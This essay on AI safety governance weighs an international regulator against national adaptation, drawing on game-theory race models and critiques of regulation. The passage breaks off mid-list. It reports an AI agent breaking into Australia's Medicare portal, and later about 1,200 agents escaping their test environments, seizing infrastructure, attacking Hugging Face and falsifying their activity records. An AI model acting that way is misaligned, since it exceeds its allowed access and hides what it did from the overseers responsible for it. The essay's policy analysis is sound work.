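# AI safety through supranational institutions or through adaptation to the technology

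## The question, the terms and the main positions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but the effects reach nearly every country. Governments, scientists and the companies disagree about who should keep the models safe. Some want an international body that sets safety rules and checks that developers follow them. Others expect such a body to fail or do harm, and would rather each society strengthen its defences and use its existing laws.

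The disagreement is easiest to follow through a case where a model from one country does harm in another, as happened on a small scale in June 2026.

### The Medicare breach

In an internal test, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, it then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed a mailbox for security tips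 from the public about the incident. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The damage was slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal holds aggregate statistics, that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But responsibility would have been divided in much the same way if the agent had got into a hospital's systems.

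OpenAI could have prevented the incident with tighter limits on the agent or with monitoring that caught it on the day. The US government could have ordered OpenAI to have both. Australia had no say over how a Californian company tests its models. It could at most attach conditions to its own market or punish the company afterwards. An international body could have helped only if its rules covered models in internal use. Many proposals centre on testing a model before release, but OpenAI had not released this agent to anyone, so a test required only at public release would have come too late.

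It was mostly up to Australia to limit the damage. The portal was a dated system, and after the breach the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government's own monitoring also missed the intrusion and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why. Still, the government could not respond until it heard about the breach, and an international rule might have helped with that. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes cross-border reporting on high-risk models and cites as a precedent the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges states to give urgent notice.

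### National, intergovernmental and supranational

National regulation is the law of one state and binds the firms within that state's reach. In an intergovernmental body, states cooperate but each keeps the power to refuse. Most UN agencies work this way. A supranational institution can make decisions that bind its member states, or firms within them, without each state consenting to each one.

The European Union is the main example of the last of these. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that an EU regulation binds private companies directly, without further law from the member states. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is such a regulation. The other international instruments the paper examines are much weaker. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, addresses its recommendation on AI to governments, and the recommendation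 has no legal force. The same is true of the recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, even though 193 countries signed up to it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI would bind the states that ratify it, but as of March 2026 none had.

Golpayegani and colleagues call all of these bodies "supranational" because they use the word for any entity that represents the interests of several countries. This common usage blurs the main point of disagreement, which is whether anyone should be able to overrule a government. On the strict definition, most of the bodies in this debate would be intergovernmental. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted many institutions with only sovereign states as members, a good deal of domestic regulation, and several overlapping bodies instead of one. Even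 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate that people most often suggest as a model, inspects states that have agreed to inspections. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

### What an international body could do

"Should there be an international body for AI?" is really several questions, because such a body could do quite different jobs. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list eight, which boil down to roughly five:

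- Assess the science, so that governments share an account of what the models can do and how dangerous they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for the climate.
- Set standards for how companies develop, test and release models, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel.
- Verify, meaning check that the parties to an agreement comply with it, for instance through audits or through data on compute (the computing power that developers use to train and run models).
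- Enforce, meaning make it costly to break the rules.
- Run joint research, as the physics laboratory CERN does, either on safety or on building frontier models.

The jobs differ greatly in how much states must give up. A scientific panel requires a government to give up almost no sovereignty, and the UN already has one for AI. Verification is more intrusive because it lets outsiders learn things that companies treat as trade secrets and governments may treat as military secrets. Enforcement is the least developed job on the list. Ho and colleagues include it in the heading of one group of functions, but they list no fines or penalties there. The closest items are certificates or licences, which a body could presumably withhold, and control over inputs such as advanced chips.

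Enforcement is also difficult because an international body's members would be states, while the developers of AI are companies. In the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026), a legal scholar who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, stresses that a few firms decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. States hold other kinds of power, over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. An international body would therefore usually have to regulate OpenAI through the US government, and the effect of its rules would depend largely on that government's willingness to apply them.

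### Adaptation and resilience

Adaptation means reducing the harm done by an AI capability that already exists or will spread, without trying to stop its development or spread. Moving the Medicare data to a safer platform was adaptation. Resilience is the ability of a society or system to absorb a shock and recover from it. A health agency that notices an intrusion within the hour and restores its files by evening is resilient, even though its defences failed.

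Building supranational institutions and adapting to the technology both take time, so much depends on the length of the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming cheap and widely available. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. The buffer can end much sooner if a developer publishes an open-weight model, because anyone can then download and run its trained parameters, and nobody can withdraw them.

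The opposite approach is non-proliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. It can lengthen the buffer, but neither would have helped much in the Medicare case, where the agent was still in the hands of the company that built it.

### Three kinds of harm

The best answer may depend on which danger one fears. In a September 2026 essay quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, separated three dangers: loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Broadening the third to include slow social harms gives a workable division.

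Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. A defence can work against every attacker, whichever model they use and wherever they live, while a restriction on models works only as long as few people have the capability. That seems to favour adaptation, at least for software, where a fix can go out in days. The case for adaptation is less clear in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute.

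Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. The Medicare incident was similar but milder, since OpenAI could presumably have switched the agent off if anyone had noticed. A worse incident came to light in July 2026. According to Robert Trager, a scholar of AI governance at Oxford, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of their test environments, took over part of the company's infrastructure and then attacked Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models. They also found ways to falsify the records of what they had done. Harm of this kind starts with the developer, and people in other countries may get no warning. Chesterman sees the global gap here, because no international red lines exist for AI that people could not control or contain. He thinks governments can manage bias and ordinary product safety by making sure existing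 human rights and product liability law applies.

Slow social harms have no single moment that could trigger an alarm. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* lists discrimination by algorithms, threats to work, unequal access to computing power and damage to young people's mental health, and criticises the Security Council's 2026 meeting on AI for leaving them out. The article calls for an international agency, even though these might seem to be matters for national labour, tax and welfare law. Its doubts about governments acting alone are reasonable, since by its account the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax of 15% unravelled once the United States pulled out.

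### The range of positions

Andrea Miotti, a campaigner, is at one end of the debate. He wants an international treaty to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence and might escape human control. The magazine Persuasion published his argument and a reply, which rejects the ban as unrealistic and instead proposes government-mandated standards, with independent experts testing the more powerful systems.

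Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, told Politico that he would prefer a new agency within the UN like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, according to Enikos' *AI*, a Greek news report. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which he and Norway's prime minister launched in September 2026, is more cautious. In it, 22 leaders ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds (levels of ability, agreed in advance, that trigger a duty or a response). The call is not binding, and neither the United States nor China had signed it at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

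Trager thinks a binding treaty between the two powers is out of reach for now and proposes a standards body. He set out the plan in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026; a Greek translation appeared as Trager (2026), *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The body would certify countries, not companies, and would leave enforcement to national regulators instead of sending inspectors to firms. Members would trade AI technology only with states that meet the standards. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) sketched an earlier version modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering.

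Others put national rules first and leave coordination between countries loose. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US Congress should create an expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency. They object to improvised regulation. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks.

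Adaptation under existing law is the position furthest from supranational institutions. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a victim of the attack described above, but doubts that cyberattacks by AI call for new regulation. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), from the conservative outlet Townhall, quotes at length from his interview with Politico, in which he said, "A lot of the legal frameworks are already here." He thinks the remaining work is mostly to enforce those laws and adapt them to AI. He was talking only about cyberattacks, and the Medicare case leaves some doubt even about those. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break in. An Australian taskforce is examining whether anyone committed a crime and whether the law is fit for purpose, according to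 ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

People can also support a position without expecting it to succeed. A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, favours an AI disarmament treaty between the United States and China but predicts that attempts at regulation will probably fail.

### Which positions fit together

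Several of these positions can be combined, and some depend on each other. Trager's standards body would have little to certify unless its members had their own laws and regulators, so it requires something like the agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart want. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues combine resilience, verification technology and diplomacy in one programme for the United States. They try to avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse. Australia is also combining approaches. Albanese signed the leaders' call, his government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and the minister wants the portal's data on a safer platform.

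In other places the two approaches do conflict. A ban on superintelligence is incompatible with pure adaptation, which leaves development alone. Non-proliferation conflicts with open-weight release, and so with any defence that relies on everyone having good models. Trager's trade restrictions would create a similar conflict, because a country without a certificate could lose access to chips and models that its own defenders need.

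None of the five positions requires a supranational institution in the strict sense. A treaty binds only the states that join it, an agency like the IAEA inspects under agreements with states, and Trager's proposed body would leave enforcement to national governments. His plan may come closest in practice, since a state that never agreed to the standards could still lose trade for failing to meet them.

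## Theory: why states might need a common authority

A government might accept a body that can overrule it if the same body can also overrule its rivals. The risks of AI cross borders, as when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, but the gains from building the best models, such as profit and military power, go mostly to the country that builds them. A government deciding how fast to develop AI therefore weighs its full gain against only its share of the possible damage.

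A government that understands this still cannot do much about it alone. If it holds back and its rival does not, it still faces much of the danger and also loses the prize. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, asks in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. States may also be tempted to free-ride, enjoying the safety that others' restraint provides without restraining themselves. Barrett (1999), an economist who studies treaties, warns that a world with no central authority may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for everyone.

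### A worked example

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or to race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gets 5. Each racer also adds a probability p of a disaster in which each state loses 100, so one racer lowers each state's expected payoff by 100p, and two racers lower it by 200p.

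| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | A: 5; B: 5 | A: 0 − 100p; B: 10 − 100p |
| **State A races** | A: 10 − 100p; B: 0 − 100p | A: 5 − 200p; B: 5 − 200p |

State A gains 5 by racing and adds 100p to its own expected losses, whatever State B does, so it does better by racing whenever p is below 5%. At p = 1%, both states race and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by restraining themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does best by defecting, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Above 5%, each state does better by restraining itself even if its rival races, so neither needs a treaty to make it hold back.

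When p is below 5%, a penalty could deter states from racing. At p = 1%, the gain from racing is 4, which is the 5 from getting ahead minus 1 in extra expected damage. If racers were certain to be caught, any penalty over 4 would outweigh that gain. If inspectors catch a racer only half the time, the penalty must exceed 8, and if they catch one racer in ten, it must exceed 40. No state is likely to agree to a penalty of 40 to protect a payoff of 5, so poor detection can prevent a treaty that every state would like to have.

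The example favors restraint by assuming that racing only moves the prize from one state to the other. If faster AI also brought new medicines and economic growth, a two-sided race might be worth 7 to each state before counting the risk. As long as p stayed below 1%, both would then be better off racing, and a treaty that stopped them would do harm.

### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can choose points between racing and holding back, such as testing a bit less or releasing a bit sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if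 its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that slightly reduces its safety precautions is slightly more likely to win, which is worth more when enmity (e) is high. But it also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. Balancing these effects, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 2, two bitter rivals (e = 1) take full precautions, while five bitter rivals take so few that the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity among the five cuts that chance to 20%.

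Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more. For two bitter rivals with μ = 2, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows anything, 33% when each knows its own capability, and 42% when both know everything. A team cuts corners on safety to catch up when it learns it is weak, or to stay ahead when it sees a close rival. But open information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and cutting corners increases speed a lot. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot.

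An international body could reduce the number of teams by merging projects and reduce enmity by sharing the benefits. The finding that information can increase risk is more awkward for such a body, since inspections might reveal how far along each side is. But Armstrong and colleagues describe a race without an inspection agreement, and they note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Inspectors might also report only whether a developer complied, without disclosing how capable its models are.

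A more serious limitation is that a disaster in this model is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove that limit and assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas imply that both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. A state that pauses can still win in their model, so "pausing" includes very careful development as well as a halt. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

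### Weakest links and total effort

*Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) distinguishes global public goods that depend on the states that contribute least from those that depend on the combined efforts of all. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because one country that fails to vaccinate can reinfect the rest. Limiting climate change depends on total effort, because a tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it.

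The worked example treats AI safety as a matter of total effort, since each racer adds its own p. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the think tank RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), treats it as a weakest-link problem. If one country accelerates, that is enough to bring the full shared loss, and a second adds nothing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in nearly all economic and military work. If the first country to reach AGI gets 10, the other gets 0, and a lone racer always wins, the RAND payoffs match the table above except where both race, in which case each state gets 5 − 100p instead of 5 − 200p.

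With that small change, racing is still the better choice below 5%, whatever the rival does. Above 5%, a state whose rival is already racing faces the full risk anyway, so it may as well race too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable. This is a coordination game, often called a stag hunt. The main obstacle to restraint is fear of the other side, since neither state would gain by racing if it trusted the other to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for much the same reason.

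Different dangers probably fit different versions. Publishing open-weight models is a weakest-link problem, because one model with dangerous skills could hurt everyone. An agreement that leaves out one capable developer therefore achieves little. Accidents in testing seem closer to a total-effort problem. Two careless companies are roughly twice as likely to have an accident as one, so a partial agreement would still help. Safety research can resemble deflecting an asteroid, another of Barrett's examples, where one capable country can protect everyone. A country that found a reliable way to control AI would have good reasons to share it even without a treaty.

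### Disagreement about the odds

Now suppose the two states disagree about p. State A thinks each racer adds a 1% chance of disaster, while State B thinks each adds 10%. State A races. State B restrains itself even though it sees A racing, because it estimates that joining in would lower its expected payoff from −10 to −15.

A treaty with strong penalties would restrain State A if A signed it, but by its own estimate A would get only 5 under the treaty and 9 by racing alone. State B could pay A to restrain itself, since B would gain 15 and A would lose only 4. Otherwise, B has to persuade A that p is above 5%, in which case A would stop without a treaty. Better inspections would not help here, but a trusted scientific panel could be as useful as an enforcer if the evidence does point to a high p.

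Expert opinion does not settle whether the risk is above or below the 5% threshold. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance. The threshold also depends on the assumed cost of 100. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* derives a general rule for two sides choosing whether to build superintelligence. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The essay is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who put the threshold "well north of 50%", which would be roughly right only if disaster were no worse than winning is good.

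Many models leave out this disagreement. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries view the risks the same way, and list this as a limitation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that signatories fear AI about as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s. This is a reasonable starting point for designing a treaty, but most governments currently seem to be stuck at an earlier stage.

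### Is there a US-China race?

American officials talk about AI as a race they must win. Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes President Trump saying in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters". Their fear of falling behind is understandable, because China is close. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power.

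China may not be running the same race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development goals first, while American companies chase superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on the industry. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to modest government investment, researchers moving between countries, and open-weight releases as signs that no real race to AGI had begun.

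Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that anyone could stay ahead in such a race for long. They argue that AI development has no end point and that knowledge leaks to competitors. Their best example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, whose approach the Chinese company DeepSeek matched in four months. If copying lets the state that holds back in the worked example keep 3 of the 10, the lone racer gets only 7, and racing is worthwhile only when p is below 2%. The main exception would be AI that speeds up its own improvement so much that followers never catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect chips and energy to limit that, but nobody can rule it out.

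If p is low, it matters less whether China is racing. Below the threshold, a lone racer gains just as much as one with a competitor, so the United States would be tempted to race even if China did not. If p is high and safety is a weakest-link problem, it matters a great deal, because an American government that wrongly believed China was racing would race for no good reason, and China could then start racing in response. Arbel and Tokson warn of such self-fulfilling beliefs, and they may be hard to correct with data. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer.

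### Changing payoffs or changing beliefs

An international body would therefore need different powers in different cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to change the payoffs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to lose by racing, because letting the rival go first looks worse. Voluntary pauses probably fail there because they don't change the incentives. Trade restrictions could, as in Trager's plan to limit AI trade to states that meet common standards. But *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that linking trade to a global public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which states would still need confidence that enough others would take part.

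In a coordination game, assurance that others will cooperate can be enough, and a body with no power to punish could provide it. The usual objection is that a state that cheated could win before anyone responded. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy for any arms control to last. Detecting cheating quickly is then as important as penalizing it heavily. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a case with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and a fairly modest prize. A state would need odds of about three to one in its favor before cheating looked rational, and quick detection could keep the odds below that.

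States can also punish each other without a central body. In a repeated version of the RAND game, each country holds back until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. This strategy keeps both countries holding back if they care enough about the future. But reaching AGI ends the game, so the threat of later punishment weakens as AGI seems closer. An outside enforcer would be most useful when AGI seems close, though states would probably be least willing to hand over power then.

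### More states and private firms

More players generally make things worse. If ten states race in the worked example and each adds 1%, the temptation for each is still 4, but the expected loss from disaster is about 10 per state, so everyone ends up with −5 instead of 5. Most countries, however, have no frontier developer to restrain. Like Australia in the Medicare case, they bear some of the risk without competing for the main prize. They therefore have a strong reason to want a common authority, but little to offer in exchange beyond money or access to their markets. The theory of environmental treaties gives them some hope. As *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains, members of a coalition can do more when a country joins and less when it leaves, which discourages leaving even without an enforcer, although the members who cut back also hurt themselves.

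Companies also change the game. In the RAND model, governments steer their developers, but a company makes its own calculation and cannot lose more than it owns. If a firm stands to gain 5 by racing and has only 20 to lose in a disaster, racing is in its interest until p reaches 25%, well above the level at which its own government would want it to stop. Firms may also influence what governments believe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the contest with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings.

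When rival companies are in the same country, its government can fix much of their problem without a treaty, through liability, licensing or mandatory testing. If p is above 5% for the country as a whole and risk adds up across developers, the government would gain by restraining its own firms even if a rival such as China did nothing. If p is lower, restraining them would benefit it only if an agreement restrained its rivals too. If one reckless developer anywhere is enough to cause the disaster, restraint is worthwhile only when other states also restrain their developers, even if p is high.

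## Theory: why adapting might work better than a new regulator

An international body with enough power to stop states from racing to develop AI could also do serious damage if it restricted the wrong things. Game-theory models of the race mostly leave out this risk because they assume that the enforcer knows what to restrict. Critics of international regulation doubt that it would. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Thierer (2023) calls control through a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He prefers constant communication between governments, informal norms and many overlapping bodies.

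The claim that a supranational regulator is "unlikely to work" is mainly a prediction that states would refuse to sign a treaty or would cheat on it. The claim that such a regulator is "unwise" is bolder, because it could be true even if every state signed and complied. The arguments for this second claim concern knowledge, speed, capture by industry, concentrated power and lost benefits. Most of them also apply to national regulators, though usually with less force.

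### What a central body can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that no planner could run an economy well, because millions of people each hold a little of the necessary knowledge and never write most of it down. In the American debate over who should regulate AI, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* similarly argues that neither Washington nor the states have the knowledge, incentives or capacity to do so effectively. An international body would be even further from the people who use the models.

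In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They give the example of a regulator classifying all AI in insurance as high-risk, although insurers could use it for anything from deciding claims to reading scanned forms. Developers can't classify the uses in advance either, because they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model.

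Hayek's argument is weaker for frontier AI models. Thousands of hospitals each know how they use chatbots, but only a handful of companies can find out whether an unreleased model can break into computers, and a regulator could require them to test for this and report the results. The companies may not know yet, however. The American Enterprise Institute's *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors and What Should They Watch* points out that even insiders are still learning what their systems can do. This is a problem for a regulator, but no less of a problem for a market, because prices can't reflect what nobody has found out.

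Governments could also get the expertise they lack from the private sector. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require developers to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Elected governments would still decide what the public wants, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve it. More speculatively, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* suggests that AI might help predict whether a rule will work.

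A paper from the Hoover Institution also separates the use of AI from its development, but argues that development is harder to regulate. Dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions work on frontier AI, they publish much of what they learn, and anyone can buy compute, so no single government can limit what capabilities exist. This is a good argument against relying on national rules for development, but a much weaker one against a common authority, since the usual reason for wanting such an authority is that no state can solve the problem alone.

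### Rules that arrive too late

In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel lists the "pacing problem" among the risks of AI, meaning that regulation may not keep up with the technology. He also worries that governments may write rules before anyone understands the problem. A treaty could have both problems, because states might rush to sign one after a frightening incident and then need years to agree on changes.

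Suppose a treaty covers every model that costs more than $100 million to train, because models that expensive to train have just become dangerous. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, then a year later a developer could train an equally dangerous model for $25 million, and the treaty would not cover it.

A treaty would be better drafted if it set capability thresholds instead of spending thresholds, much like the performance standards Broughel prefers, which specify a result and leave the method open. A standing technical committee could then update the tests without a new round of ratification. But if its updates bound members who had not agreed to them, the committee would be supranational in the strict sense, so members would have to give up more power to get faster rule changes.

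Adaptation is slow too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work around it, as factories did with electricity. That would leave time to adjust to changes in employment. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledges that this slow pace offers little protection against attackers. A criminal can use a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may need years to replace its software.

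### Who would shape the rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Critics of AI regulation have some reason to suspect it, since leading companies asked for rules early. Broughel mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for oversight of the most powerful systems and that Microsoft published its own blueprint. Either company could easily afford a $10 million licence, but the expense could bankrupt a start-up.

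Having fewer developers could also make AI less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many products rely on the same model, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them. Only the staff of a few companies would have the deep access that some safety research requires.

The evidence that the companies want to shut out competitors is mixed, though. Broughel also notes that OpenAI suggested thresholds, for instance based on compute, that would exempt small developers. Capture can produce weak rules as easily as burdensome ones, and weak rules are probably the bigger worry for safety. Leaving AI unregulated also does not stop companies from influencing governments. AI companies already promote the idea in Washington that the US is in a race with China.

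An international body might resist pressure from the companies better than a national agency, because most of its members would have no frontier developer to protect. But it could also be weaker, since it would depend on the companies' expertise and on the two governments that host most of them. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators have a similar weakness. If developers can choose who regulates them, they may choose the most lenient, so a government would have to check the regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that are too lax.

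### One authority and one mistake

Thierer worries most about surveillance. Much of his study responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has suggested that some future technologies may be so destructive that only worldwide monitoring and preventive policing could contain them. Thierer replies that such a system could not cover every place where risky research might happen, would scare scientists away from useful work and would make severe repression possible. In a 2023 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he describes this as accepting a real existential risk, authoritarian control of computing and science, to avoid a hypothetical one.

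Most current proposals, including Trager's standards body, ask for far less, but modest controls might have to expand. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. At first, governments only have to watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

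How much surveillance a rule requires depends on its target. Toner distinguishes frontier targets, the most advanced systems at any time, from fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Frontier training currently takes enormous computing clusters, which are hard to hide. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so keeping it away from everyone means watching more and more people. Thierer's objection is therefore strong against a permanent ban on a fixed capability but fairly weak against oversight of the frontier. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, which is reasonable to ask about any proposed treaty. For example, supporters could say whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit where researchers can move.

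A single authority's mistakes also apply everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer polycentric governance, with several regulators that ideally compete. Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If one regulator decides for ten countries, there is a 10% chance that all ten approve it and a 90% chance that none does. If ten independent regulators decide, one country approves it on average, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. Whether that is safer depends on how far the harm spreads.

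If harm stays inside the country that approved the model, the expected damage is the same with one regulator or ten, but ten are safer because the unharmed countries can help the harmed one and learn from its error. If an approval anywhere puts everyone at risk, ten regulators are much worse because there is a 65% chance that at least one approves the model, which is the weakest-link problem again. One compromise would be a common minimum standard that states may exceed, although too strict a minimum would still hold everyone back.

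### What delay costs

Any rule that slows AI down also delays the benefits it could bring. Broughel's example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to produce beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. European rules on genetically modified crops delayed it, and nothing can make up for the years that people who needed it went without. He adds that economic growth makes societies better able to deal with dangers of every kind, including ones nobody has thought of.

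Some harms of regulation are hard to see because they are things people stop doing. A writer who advises companies says in a Manhattan Institute article that some of them dropped hiring algorithms that chose more on merit than people did, because the algorithms were not worth the legal risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the American government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which included export controls, a proposal for built-in government access and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

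In each of these cases, society could have corrected the harms that regulators feared. The calculation changes if the possible harm is permanent. Suppose that waiting a year would cut the chance of a permanent disaster by one percentage point. Waiting is then worthwhile if the disaster would be more than 100 times as bad as losing a year of AI's new benefits. Losing all future benefits might well be that bad, but a severe, temporary blackout would not. If nobody uses the year to make AI safer, waiting may not reduce the risk at all.

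Broughel warns against letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss justify any sacrifice, a trap philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The warning is fair for a chance of one in a billion, but much less convincing at the roughly 5% that median survey forecasts often give for human extinction. He could reasonably question those forecasts, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. They think such numbers are little more than personal judgment, because forecasters have no set of similar past events or precise model to base them on.

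A pause at the frontier would also leave existing models in use. Hospitals could keep using this year's AI while developers tested next year's. The loss would be the added benefit of the newer models, which could still be large if they could cure diseases that current models cannot.

### How adaptation would work

Criticising regulators does not show that the alternative works. Bernardi and colleagues give the clearest account of it. They follow an AI risk through five steps:

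1. Someone develops a capability.
2. The capability spreads to more users.
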